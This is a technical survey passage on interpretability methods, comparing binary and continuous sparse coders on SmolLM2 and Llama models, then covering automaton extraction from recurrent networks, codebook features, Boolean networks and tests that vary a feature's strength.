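On SmolLM2-135M, binary skip transcoders matched or beat continuous ones on fuzzing in every layer and for every k when each feature counted equally. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they fire, continuous coders scored slightly higher. The binary features that fire extremely often tend to have low scores. In layer 9, the most frequent binary feature was active on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature was active on more than 10%.

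A few such features can change the result substantially. Suppose 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.4. The plain average is 0.895, but the average weighted by how often each feature fires is 0.48. The plain average is suitable for browsing a list of features, but explaining what the coder does on a given text requires the weighted one, because the frequent feature will be in the explanation half the time. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that activation is also uneven in ordinary coders, with 3.3% of the features in the median sparse autoencoder accounting for half of its total activation magnitude.

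On the larger model, binary coders won under both ways of counting:

| Score on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Each type had only one run, so chance may explain part of the gap. The two experiments also differed in more than model size. For the larger model, Quirke and colleagues used a different optimiser and trained on the data mixture from the last stage of that model's training.

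A perfect score can overstate how well an explanation fits a feature. One binary feature scored perfectly with an explanation about the verb "search" and its variants, but closer inspection found several uses of these words that did not activate it. The test missed them because its non-activating passages were random and seldom mentioned searching. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in the explanations of GPT-2 neurons.

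Binary coders did better on sparse probing, which trains a small classifier to recognise a concept from a few of the coder's features. Quirke and colleagues also fine-tuned some coders beforehand so that the patched model's predictions stayed close to those of the original model.

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
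| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

According to the paper's text, binary coders are behind until fine-tuning, but its figures show them ahead in three of the four layers both before and after fine-tuning. As with the classifiers for bit vectors, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects.

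In one experiment, Quirke and colleagues intervened on the features of a binary transcoder for layer 9. They sorted the features by fuzzing score, a measure of readability, and divided them into bins with about the same total number of activations. They then switched off one bin at a time and measured the rise in loss. Almost all bins raised the loss by nearly the same amount, but the two with the highest scores raised it more.

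Matching the bins by activations makes the comparison fair, because a feature that fires on half of all tokens counts as much as 500 features that fire on 0.1% each. The unreadable features thus contribute about as much per activation as most of the readable ones, so they can't be dismissed as noise. But the average loss measures only how much a group of features matters. It doesn't test whether turning off a feature changes the predictions that an explanation like "words about searching" implies should change.

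### Does polysemanticity always come back?

Quirke and colleagues conclude that they "cannot recommend binary sparse coders for most purposes". They suspect that the coder moves the information formerly in weak activations into features that fire very often, and that polysemanticity can therefore never be eliminated entirely. If so, trying to break activations down fully into interpretable features would be a mistake. They acknowledge that they can't prove this, and there is little evidence for it. On the larger model, weighting by frequency lowered the binary coder's fuzzing score by 0.08 and the continuous coder's by 0.12, and the binary coder still scored higher.

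Quirke and colleagues also name limitations that could account for the result on the smaller model. They trained all their coders on one corpus, so other text might give different results. Width seems a more serious limitation. A continuous feature can represent many gradations with one vector, while a binary coder needs several features to do the same, so it may need to be much wider. They think the best width might be too large to train. A wider coder isn't necessarily better, though, since an infinitely wide one could give every input its own feature, which would explain nothing.

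Some of their coders also had many dead features, which never fire and so reduce the usable width. Nearly all features were dead in binary autoencoders trained with Adam, a standard optimiser. The problem is largely solvable for ordinary TopK autoencoders. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a recipe that trains dead features on whatever the other features fail to reconstruct. With this recipe, only 7% of features were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million features, compared with up to 90% in large autoencoders without such measures. If a similar recipe works for binary coders, the frequent features might turn out to be a side effect of poor training.

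The frequent features might also be parts of a continuous quantity. Suppose a network represents a quantity from 0 to 7 along one direction d, with all eight values equally common. One continuous feature can represent it, but binary features need at least three, for example with the vectors 4d, 2d and d, like the digits of a binary number. The feature with vector d is on for 1, 3, 5 and 7, so it fires on half of all inputs. It would look polysemantic because its examples have nothing obvious in common, even though the network represents a single quantity. Quirke and colleagues did not test whether their frequent features combine in this way, but they suggest mixing binary and continuous features because some concepts are better expressed as continuous values. The designer could fix the proportion in advance, or training could determine it from the data.

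A feature can even look polysemantic when the network's own features are perfectly binary, because the encoder may misread them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) proves this for two independent features that are each on or off, with vectors φ1 and φ2 and some random noise:

x = φ1z1 + φ2z2 + noise

If the vectors overlap, meaning that W = φ1·φ2 isn't zero, no encoder that applies a function to a single weighted sum of x can always give the correct probability that feature 1 is on. The log-odds of that probability are

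a1 + log[(1 + e^(a2 − W)) / (1 + e^(a2))]

where a1 and a2 measure the evidence for each feature on its own. The second term is close to 0 when feature 2 is clearly off and close to −W when it is clearly on. Suppose φ1·φ1 is 4, W is 2, and feature 1 is on half the time. If feature 2 is off, the best cutoff for φ1·x is 2, but if feature 2 is on, the best cutoff is 4. A coder that sets the cutoff at 2 will often report feature 1 when only feature 2 is on. An observer would see one feature that responds to two unrelated things, although the mistake is in the encoder. The proof doesn't directly cover TopK, which decides by comparing features with each other, but a ranking doesn't subtract the overlap either.

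### An autoencoder that penalizes frequent features

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, attack frequent features directly. Their autoencoder has no TopK step. A feature is on whenever its pre-activation is at least zero, so each has a fixed threshold and the number of active features can vary. It also uses the slope of a sigmoid for the gradient. What keeps the features sparse is a penalty computed over a batch of 512 activation vectors:

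H = −Σ p_i log2 p_i

where p_i is the share of the batch on which feature i is on. A feature that is on for half the batch adds 0.5 to the penalty, and one that is on for 1% adds 0.07. A second penalty discourages features from varying together. Because the features are binary, these quantities are easy to compute, and this is the main reason Cho and colleagues binarize. With continuous activations, estimating the entropy would require integrals over thousands of dimensions.

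The first test of the method used artificial data, made by adding up a random selection from r perpendicular vectors. Such data contain r bits of information, and the autoencoder's estimate matched r. This is encouraging, but perpendicular vectors don't overlap, so the test doesn't cover the case in which a one-layer encoder must fail. Estimating the right number of bits also doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder found the right features.

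For language models, Cho and colleagues trained their autoencoder on about 6.6 million activation vectors per layer and compared it with several continuous ones. Because a binary feature is only on or off, they ranked features by "burstiness", the logarithm of the distance between a feature's state and its average state. They counted the ten highest-ranked features for each token as active. GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini then used five examples to describe what a feature's tokens have in common, and judged whether the description fitted further examples. A feature's score is the share of those further examples that fitted.

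The table compares the binary autoencoder with the TopK one, using the scores from GPT-4.1-mini. The first four rows are layers of Llama 3.2-1B, and the last is a layer of Llama 3.2-3B.

| Layer | Reconstruction error, binary | TopK | Active features, binary | TopK | Mean score, binary | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 3,012 | 3,531 | 0.422 | 0.439 |
| 9 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 4,675 | 3,179 | 0.370 | 0.450 |
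| 11 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 5,464 | 3,417 | 0.360 | 0.440 |
| 14 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 6,120 | 2,702 | 0.324 | 0.389 |
| 20 (3B) | 0.07 | 0.05 | 9,308 | 3,234 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

The binary autoencoder found more active features in every layer but the fifth, though its average score was always lower and its reconstruction always somewhat worse. Cho and colleagues attribute the low scores to complex features that are hard to put into words. They note that without the low-scoring features, the binary average in layer 11 rises to 0.574 for the best 3,500, compared with 0.452 for TopK (both judged by GPT-4.1). But they dropped low-scoring features only from their own autoencoder. If we also drop the TopK features that scored zero, the remaining 2,684 average 0.575, so the binary autoencoder's advantage in that layer is about 800 more features of similar quality. In layer 14, the same correction gives TopK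 a higher average, 0.56 compared with 0.50, but about half as many features.

Cho and colleagues suggest that their method splits continuous attributes, such as colour values, into several binary features, which may explain some of the extra features. They also tested a version that treats each group of bits as the digits of one number before decoding. With four bits per number, the error in layer 11 fell from 0.011 to 0.0066 and the number of active features fell from 5,464 to 2,841, while the average score rose slightly. We would expect these changes if some binary features had been digits of a continuous quantity, but the experiment doesn't identify any such quantity.

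The only causal test was a steering experiment on film reviews. Llama 3.2-1B classifies reviews as positive or negative more accurately when the prompt contains solved examples. Cho and colleagues encoded layer 11 activations from 512 prompts with eight examples and 512 without any, and computed how much more often each feature was on in the first group. They kept the 256 largest differences, decoded them into one vector and added it to the model's activations on prompts without examples. This raised accuracy more than vectors built from the other autoencoders did. The features' vectors can therefore help steer the model, but the experiment added 256 of them at once, each multiplied by a fractional difference and an adjustable strength, so it did not test the effect of switching one feature from 0 to 1.

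### Why the verdicts differ

Cho and colleagues call their autoencoder a powerful tool, while Quirke and colleagues advise against binary coders for most purposes. Yet when every feature is counted equally, binary coders had the better readability scores in Quirke and colleagues' paper and scored worse than TopK in Cho and colleagues' paper. Cho and colleagues base their verdict mainly on the number of features, which Quirke and colleagues don't use as a criterion. Quirke and colleagues give weight to the loss after patching and to how often features fire. Cho and colleagues don't report that loss or a frequency-weighted score.

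The entropy penalty may prevent some frequent features, but the scoring method also hides them. A feature that is on for half of all tokens is always 0.5 away from its average, while a rare feature that is on is almost 1 away, so the first feature never counts as active when ten rare features are on. A feature that is on 95% of the time can count as active when it switches off. The scores also come only from examples where the feature counted as active, so a description that is too broad is not penalized for fitting examples where the feature does not count as active.

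Both papers measure reconstruction (how well the coder copies activations or replaces part of the network) and readability (how well a description matches a feature's activity). Neither measures interventional accuracy, which is the share of changes to a feature that have the predicted effect on the network.

| | Quirke and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Unexplained variance and loss after patching | Distance from the original activations |
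| Readability | Predicting when a feature is on and when it is off | Confirming descriptions on active examples |
| Interventions | Loss after switching off groups of features | Accuracy after adding a mixture of 256 features |

Good results on the first two don't imply success on the third. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained continuous sparse autoencoders with key components frozen at random values. A language model then described and scored 200 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder, and many of these features still corresponded to a single abstract concept each. A feature can therefore be easy to describe even if training never aligned it with the variables the network uses.

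## Tasks whose true states are known

Nobody has a correct list of the features in a language model, so researchers can't check a sparse coder's features against one. Some small tasks do have a correct set of states. For example, a person reading a string of 0s and 1s one symbol at a time can decide whether it contains an even number of 1s by remembering only whether the count so far is even or odd. If a network learns this task, researchers can compare the states they find inside it with these two states.

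A machine that works like this is a finite automaton. It has a fixed number of states, including a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each pair of state and input symbol. The machine accepts a string if it finishes reading it in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise.

### Extracting an automaton from a network

A recurrent network also reads its input one symbol at a time. After each symbol x_t it computes a new hidden state h_t, which is a list of activations, from the symbol and the previous hidden state:

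h_t = g(h_(t−1), x_t)

The hidden state is the network's only memory of what it has read, so it is the obvious counterpart of the automaton's state. To extract an automaton, researchers record the hidden states on many strings, cluster them and treat each cluster as a state. They then take a hidden state from each cluster, feed in each possible symbol and note which cluster the next hidden state falls into. Finally, they minimize the automaton by merging states that give the same outputs whatever symbols follow.

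*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) reviews two older ways to form the clusters. Omlin and Giles divided the range of each unit into equal intervals, while others used k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. Both methods fix the clusters before extraction begins and can't refine them if they are too coarse.

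### Kolen's objection

In the early 1990s, Kolen objected in *Fool's Gold* that such clusters may not be states. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Clustering groups hidden states by how close they are, but two close hidden states can give very different outputs for the same future inputs.

One of Kolen's examples is a rule that doubles a number and drops the whole part, so that 0.8 becomes 0.6. The output is A if the number is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if it is above 2/3. Suppose this number is the hidden state of a network that receives the same input at every step, and compare two starting values:

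| Step | Starting from 0.10 | Starting from 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 (A) | 0.11 (A) |
| 1 | 0.20 (A) | 0.22 (A) |
| 2 | 0.40 (B) | 0.44 (B) |
| 3 | 0.80 (C) | 0.88 (C) |
| 4 | 0.60 (B) | 0.76 (C) |
| 5 | 0.20 (A) | 0.52 (B) |

Almost any clustering would put the hidden states 0.10 and 0.11 together, but their first four outputs match and the fifth differs. Smaller clusters only delay this divergence. If two hidden states differ by one millionth, they are about half a unit apart after 19 steps. Each output region is a third of a unit wide, so their outputs must then differ.

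An extraction method can easily miss this. Suppose the method uses the three output regions as its clusters and tests one hidden state from each. If it tests 0.10 for region A, the next value is 0.20, which is also in A, so the extracted machine stays in A forever. If it tests 0.20 instead, the machine moves from A to B. A researcher who tests both values will see A lead to both A and B on the same input and may conclude that the network behaves randomly, although the rule is deterministic.

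Kolen demonstrated the effect in a recurrent network with three units by starting it from a thousand hidden states inside a ball of radius 0.01. After ten steps, all the states still produced the same output. After 17, some produced one output and some the other, and after 50 they had spread over the whole region that the network's hidden states occupy.

His other objection is that the choice of clusters can determine what kind of machine a researcher finds. Suppose an observer watches a dot on a spinning wheel and writes "r" or "l" at regular intervals, depending on whether the dot is on the right or the left. Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's of about the same length. The sequences from wheels of all speeds together form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because it would have to store run lengths that have no upper limit. If the observer divides the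 circle into three regions instead of two, the language belongs to a more complex class, although the wheels move as before.

These examples show that extraction can fail, but not how often it fails in trained networks. The doubling rule is an extreme case because it magnifies every difference, whereas many networks shrink differences. For example, a unit might compute tanh(3h) from its previous activation h, where tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. Starting values of 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.905 and 0.991 after one step, and both are about 0.995 after three. Every positive starting value converges to about 0.995 and every negative one to about −0.995, so "positive" and "negative" are genuine states of this unit.

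Some trained networks seem to behave like finite automata. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports that networks trained on short strings often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up to 1,000, and that they emulated finite automata. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén agree that recurrent networks can reliably represent an automaton's states as regions of their activation space, but point out that they can also learn languages that no finite automaton can process.

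Kolen himself accepted extraction as a way to design automata. An engineer who keeps the automaton and discards the network doesn't need to know whether the network worked the same way. Kolen also thought that clustering was safe in feedforward networks because each layer keeps neighbouring points close together. This seems too optimistic, since neighbours can fall on opposite sides of a later unit's cutoff, and Friedman and colleagues' clustered transformers failed on unfamiliar bracket patterns.

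### Letting the network correct the states

Weiss and colleagues use L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987, so that they don't have to fix the clusters in advance. L\* learns an automaton from a teacher that answers two types of question. A membership query asks whether a particular string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is right, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a string on which it fails. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) extends the method to transformers. It explains that finding the smallest automaton that fits a given set of examples is computationally hard in general, but with both types of query, L\*'s running time grows only polynomially with the number of states.

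For the even-or-odd task, L\* might begin with the empty string, which the network accepts, and "1", which it rejects, so the two must lead to different states. The network also accepts "11". If its outputs after "11" match its outputs after the empty string on every continuation tried so far, L\* assigns both strings to the same state. This follows the definition of a state that Kolen demanded, because L\* separates strings by the network's later outputs, regardless of how close their hidden states are.

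The network can answer membership queries directly, but equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second automaton by dividing up the hidden states, starting with a single region that contains all of them, and compare it with the one from L\*. When the two automata disagree about a string, the network decides between them:

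- If the automaton from L\* is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample and L\* revises its automaton.
- If the automaton built from the regions is wrong, one region contains hidden states with different futures. The procedure splits that region and compares again.

A concrete input therefore justifies every split after the first. The first split is cruder and divides the space along the ten units with the largest differences, because otherwise the procedure could stop at a tiny, wrong automaton. This still happened once, when the two automata agreed on a two-state machine that matched the network poorly. Agreement between the automata does not prove that either is equivalent to the network.

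The method recovered all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata, and in 36 cases the extraction produced exactly the language the network was trained to recognise. For networks trained on ten-state automata, the extracted machines matched the network on at least 99.8% of sampled strings, even at length 1,000.

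The older methods did much worse on the same networks. Dividing each unit's range in two produced incomplete automata, often with over 60,000 states, that covered almost no strings of length 1,000. These automata were often more than 99% accurate on the strings they did cover, but Weiss and colleagues note that with 2⁵⁰ possible regions, each hidden state may have had its own region.

Balanced parentheses are a harder case, because no finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting. Each automaton that L\* produced was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. The automata reached a depth of eight, compared with two or three when Weiss and colleagues looked for counterexamples by random sampling. K-means with up to 100 clusters never produced an automaton that was correct to any depth.

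The search also found errors in the networks. One network classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly but accepted a string with unbalanced parentheses. Another had perfect accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples for simple email addresses, yet accepted "25.net". Extraction from the email network ran out of time after producing a 134-state automaton with almost random accuracy on the training set. A network can therefore have perfect test accuracy on a task with a small set of correct states without using those states.

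Although L\* uses only a network's outputs, its results also apply to causal interventions on the hidden state. Suppose a researcher runs a recurrent network on one string, replaces its whole hidden state with the one it reaches after another string v, and then feeds it a string w. The past affects later steps only through the hidden state, so the output is the same as on v followed by w. This interchange intervention is therefore equivalent to testing the network on another string. An automaton that matched the network on every string would be exact for all such interventions, in the sense of Beckers and Halpern's condition.

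This argument doesn't cover swaps of only part of the hidden state, or hidden states that no string produces, such as the centre of a cluster. It also doesn't apply directly to transformers, which can attend to every earlier position and don't pass everything through one hidden state.

### From hidden states to programs

Numbering an automaton's states doesn't explain what they mean. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) try to find that meaning by turning a recurrent network into a short Python program. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing what it computes. It clusters the hidden states, labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers where possible, and records the transitions in a table. Finally, it searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table.

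In one task, the network adds two binary numbers column by column. Its 10,000 recorded hidden states form four tight clusters, one for each combination of the bit it outputs and the bit it carries to the next column. When a network stores whole numbers, its hidden states form a regular grid instead. For example, one-dimensional hidden states of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 would lie on a grid with spacing 1.5, because they equal 1.5k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. Such a network is discrete, but it may need more states as the numbers get larger.

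MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed to solve from examples. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks didn't learn perfectly, so the benchmark favours networks with clean states. The networks for the 30 unsolved tasks may still have had discrete states, since the search for formulas may have been the step that failed.

A program counted as a success if it solved the task with 100% accuracy. When the recurrent network also solves the task, this is good evidence that the program predicts the effects of swapping the whole hidden state, but it doesn't show that the program's variables exist separately in the network. MIPS tries every way to label the clusters with bits (24 ways for four clusters and 40,320 for eight) and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Michaud and colleagues found that the four clusters of the addition network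 form a parallelogram, so the same shift in the hidden state can change the carry bit whatever the output bit is. In other cases the clusters looked more random. The states may still be real there, while their division into separate bits comes from the search for a short program.

### When a proof about the machine covers the network

Even a very long test can miss an error that appears only on longer inputs. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained small networks to do arithmetic by moving around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The networks learned from recordings of an expert program's actions but never saw its internal states. After training on numbers of at most three digits, several added 5,000-digit numbers correctly, which can take over 50 million consecutive correct actions.

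Papazov and colleagues show why this isn't conclusive by building a 14-state machine for binary addition. It matches the real expert, which has 11 states, on every input up to the training length, but stops too early on longer ones. For two ordinary finite automata, one can calculate how long the test strings must be to reveal any difference. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for machines that also write on an unlimited grid, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program eventually stops).

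They therefore extracted finite machines from the trained networks and proved the machines correct. One extraction method links hidden states within a distance ε of each other, treats each linked group as a state and merges groups until every transition has a single result. If this leads to a contradiction, it halves ε and starts again. The other method applies to a version of the network in which every transition is a probability distribution over next states. Further training pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and the researcher keeps only the most probable transition. The AI model GPT-6 Astra wrote the eight proofs of correctness, and Papazov and colleagues checked them.

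These proofs apply to the extracted machines. A proof also covers the network only if the network's hidden states never leave the machine's states. With the first extraction method, this means that no further input can add to or contradict the extracted transitions. In one case the transitions stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, but a later run could still change them.

The condition for the probabilistic version is more precise. At any time, the network's hidden state should put nearly all its weight on the machine's current state. Let ε now be the largest total deviation from this ideal over all valid runs, and ρ the largest rounding error in the score of any action. Let μ be the smallest lead that the correct action has over any other when all the weight is on the correct state. The network always takes the same action as the machine if

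μ > ε + 2ρ

For example, suppose the correct action leads by 0.5, and 5% of the weight has leaked into other states. The deviation is 0.1, because one state has 0.05 too little and the others together have 0.05 too much. In the worst case, the correct action trails by 1 in those other states, and its overall lead is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.425. This is still positive, so the leak does not change the action.

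This answers Kolen's objection for networks that satisfy the condition, because their hidden states may differ as long as the differences stay below a fixed limit. Differences can't double in this type of network, because multiplying by a matrix whose columns are probabilities never increases the total difference between two hidden states. But new leaks can add up. If one ten-millionth of the weight leaked at every step and never returned, about 78% of it would be in the wrong states after 15 million steps. That is roughly the length of the longest run that Papazov and colleagues sampled when their networks simulated other programs. Whether leaked weight returns depends on the transitions, because it rejoins the rest when two states lead to the same next state. Papazov and colleagues assume in their proof that the differences stay below the limit, and they support that assumption with experiments.

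The bound also applies only to valid runs. A researcher who swaps hidden states could put the network in a state that never occurs with the current contents of the grid, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

### Codebook features

Researchers can build discrete states into a network instead of searching for them after training. *Finite State Machine Induction*, an early example by Das and Mozer, uses a recurrent network that clusters its own hidden states as it learns. The method assumes that each hidden state is a noisy version of one of a finite set of states.

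Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, applied the idea to transformers. They gave parts of the network a codebook, which is a list of vectors, usually 10,000 of them, called codes. The codebook compares the activations a with each code c_i by cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point in the same direction:

sim(a, c_i) = (a · c_i) / (|a| |c_i|)

It then replaces the activations with the sum of the k most similar codes. Suppose a is (3, 4) and the codes are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 2). Their cosine similarities to a are 0.99, 0.6 and 0.8. With k = 1 the output is (1, 1), and with k = 2 it is (1, 1) + (0, 2) = (1, 3). Activations of (30, 40) would give the same results because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so the later layers receive no information about strength, as in a binary sparse coder. With k = 1, the codebook is a single variable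 with 10,000 states, which can carry at most 14 bits.

Tamkin and colleagues tested codebooks on a task with 100 known states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has ten randomly chosen successors, all equally likely. The network sees a sequence of states as a string of digits and predicts the next digit, so it must learn which two digits make up a state and which states may follow. Their networks had four layers, with codebooks either on the attention heads alone or also on the MLP blocks, which contain the neurons.

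| Codebooks | Codes active per codebook (k) | Loss | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.179 | 96.77% |
| Attention only | 1 | 1.18 | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 1.269 | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 1.204 | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 1.183 | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 1.178 | 95.82% |

The last column shows how often the network moved to a permitted state when it generated its own sequences. This rate fell by a third with one code per codebook, even though the loss rose by only 0.09. Most of the loss in this task is unavoidable because the next state is a random choice among ten, so even a perfect model has a loss of about ln 10 = 2.30 per state, or 1.15 per digit. A rise of 0.09 is large compared with the small part of the loss that is avoidable.

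Tamkin and colleagues analysed the network with the lowest share of valid transitions, which has one code per attention and MLP codebook. In its last three MLP layers, they found codes that activate on the second digit of a particular state, and others that activate on a particular digit after a particular state. As state detectors, the state codes had an average precision of 97.1%, meaning that nearly all the tokens that activated a code belonged to its state. The best single neurons averaged 70.5% when their thresholds were set to detect the same share of cases. Each of these layers has only 128 neurons, too few for each of the 100 states and 686 combinations of a state and a following digit to have its own.

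Tamkin and colleagues tested whether the codes have the expected effect by swapping them on 500 random transitions. They replaced the current state's code with another state's, let the network continue, and compared its prediction for the next digit with the one expected for the new state. Swapping the state codes in the MLP layers moved the prediction most of the way to the expected one. Swapping the codes for a state and a digit made the network's prediction nearly identical to the expected one. Swapping codes in a single MLP layer or in all the attention layers had a much smaller effect, so the information about the state is spread over several MLP layers.

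This is much stronger evidence than the precision of the codes. Each code is a fixed vector, so nothing varies within a state that could change the result. But Tamkin and colleagues report only an average over the 500 transitions, and they measured only the next digit, although the state should also determine which digits can come later.

The later layers also merge some of the 100 states. When two states activate the same code, their predictions for the next digit tend to be much more similar than those of two random states. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that these layers are preparing the prediction rather than identifying the state. Merging two states doesn't harm the next-digit prediction if both states predict the same thing, but their successors can share the same first digits and still differ in their second digits. Some other part of the network must then preserve the difference.

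The swap results also describe a network that fine-tuning had changed. Tamkin and colleagues added the codebooks to a trained network and then continued to train all its weights, so that it learned to work with them. They also tried freezing the network's weights and training only the codebooks. The table gives the results for attention codebooks, measured by the share of valid transitions on the 100-state task and by next-token accuracy on text.

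| Training | 100-state task | Children's stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and codebooks | 96.39% | 57.91% | 46.16% |
| Codebooks only, on the network's task | 58.48% | 47.08% | 31.22% |
| Codebooks only, to copy the activations | 43.44% | 51.73% | 28.35% |

The attention-only codebooks hardly reduced accuracy on the 100-state task after fine-tuning, but on the frozen network the share of valid transitions fell to 58% at best. So this method couldn't describe the original network's activations with a few interchangeable codes. A better method might, but the successful swaps are evidence only about the fine-tuned network.

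Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models with codebooks, one with 21 million parameters on children's stories and one with 410 million on Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Loss, children's stories | Loss, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without codebooks | 1.57 | 2.41 |
| Attention codebooks, k = 8 | 1.66 | 2.74 |
| Attention codebooks, k = 64 | – | 2.55 |
| MLP codebooks, k = 100 | 1.57 | 3.03 |

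On Wikipedia, attention codebooks with eight active codes hurt performance about as much as switching to a much smaller model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks, which had a loss of 2.72. Splitting the MLP activations into 16 parts with separate codebooks lowered the loss from 3.03 to 2.57.

In these models, Tamkin and colleagues activated codes that seemed to represent a topic. Activating eight dragon codes raised the share of stories that mentioned dragons from 2.5% to 65%. In the Wikipedia model, replacing all the active codes in eight attention heads with football codes raised mentions of football from 7.5% to 95%. These codes affect the topic, but natural text has no list of true states, so the experiment can't show whether the codes divide the topics correctly.

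### Networks that are Boolean from the start

Some networks have on/off units by design. *Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata* (Dhayalkar, 2026) describes one in which each unit is 1 if the number of its active inputs exceeds a threshold β, and 0 otherwise. A unit with three inputs computes OR if β is 0.5, since one active input is enough, and AND if β is 2.5, since all three must be active. Dhayalkar proves that such a network can exactly simulate an alternating automaton, whose states can require either one or all of several paths to succeed. The network can sometimes use n units where a simpler type of automaton would need 2ⁿ states. In controlled experiments, a continuous version trained on labelled strings recovered the correct automaton and its AND and OR units.

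Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, build a network from its explanation. Their algorithm learns a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates from part of a truth table, then translates it into a ReLU network that computes exactly the same function. The guarantee applies to small groups of neurons that together form a gate, not to each neuron separately. It also assumes inputs are 0 or 1. For example, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes AND for such inputs, but if an experimenter sets a to 0.6 while b is 1, the output is 0.6, which isn't a possible value in the circuit. Ordinary trained networks were more accurate than the networks built this way in some of the paper's experiments and less accurate in others.

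Networks that learn their logic by gradient descent usually have to be continuous during training. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method in which each unit of the final network computes one of the 16 possible Boolean functions of two inputs. During training, the unit computes a weighted mixture of continuous versions of these functions, such as xy for AND. After training, it keeps only the function with the largest weight.

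Suppose a unit mixes AND, with a weight of 0.6, and OR, with a weight of 0.4. On the inputs 1 and 0, AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the unit outputs 0.4. After the unit becomes a pure AND gate, it outputs 0. The next layer was trained with 0.4 as its input, and errors like this in many units can change the network's answer. Wang and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the discretization gap. A substitution test measures the same kind of loss in an ordinary network.

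Their remedy was to make the network discrete one layer at a time. Once the first layer had settled, they fixed its Boolean functions and continued to train the later layers, which could then adapt to true 0s and 1s. The gap shrank as they treated more layers this way, but making every layer discrete during training didn't give the best final accuracy, probably because it left the network too little freedom to keep learning. As with codebooks, good performance depended on training the rest of the network to use the discrete values.

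The finished networks reached 99.38% accuracy on handwritten digits but 72.56% on the object photographs of CIFAR-10, well below Chan and colleagues' network with ordinary activations. The effect of flipping any unit in a Boolean network can be calculated exactly from the network's gates. But after pruning, the CIFAR-10 network has about 1.08 million Boolean operations, far too many for a person to read as an explanation.

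## Changing a feature's strength while it stays on

The units of a Boolean network can only be 0 or 1, but a feature in an ordinary network can be weakly or strongly on, so we have to check whether its strength affects anything downstream. The most direct way is to keep the feature on, vary its strength and see what changes.

### Running the test and reading the result

The researcher records the feature's activation on real inputs that turn it on and picks several values from the range observed, such as the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. For each input, they set the feature to each of these values, leave the layer's other activations unchanged and let the rest of the network run. They also run the input with the feature switched off. The table shows three possible results, using invented numbers. The output is the logit of a predicted word, the raw score that the network turns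 into a probability.

| Strength | Flat | Stepped | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A flat response supports the two-state description only if switching the feature off changes the output. Otherwise, the feature is irrelevant to this output. The stepped response shows that "on" contains two states with different effects, so the description needs a third state. In the graded column, every strength has its own effect, so no small set of states describes the feature exactly. Switching the feature off from a strength of 4 lowers the logit by 4 in all three columns, so this experiment alone can't distinguish the three responses.

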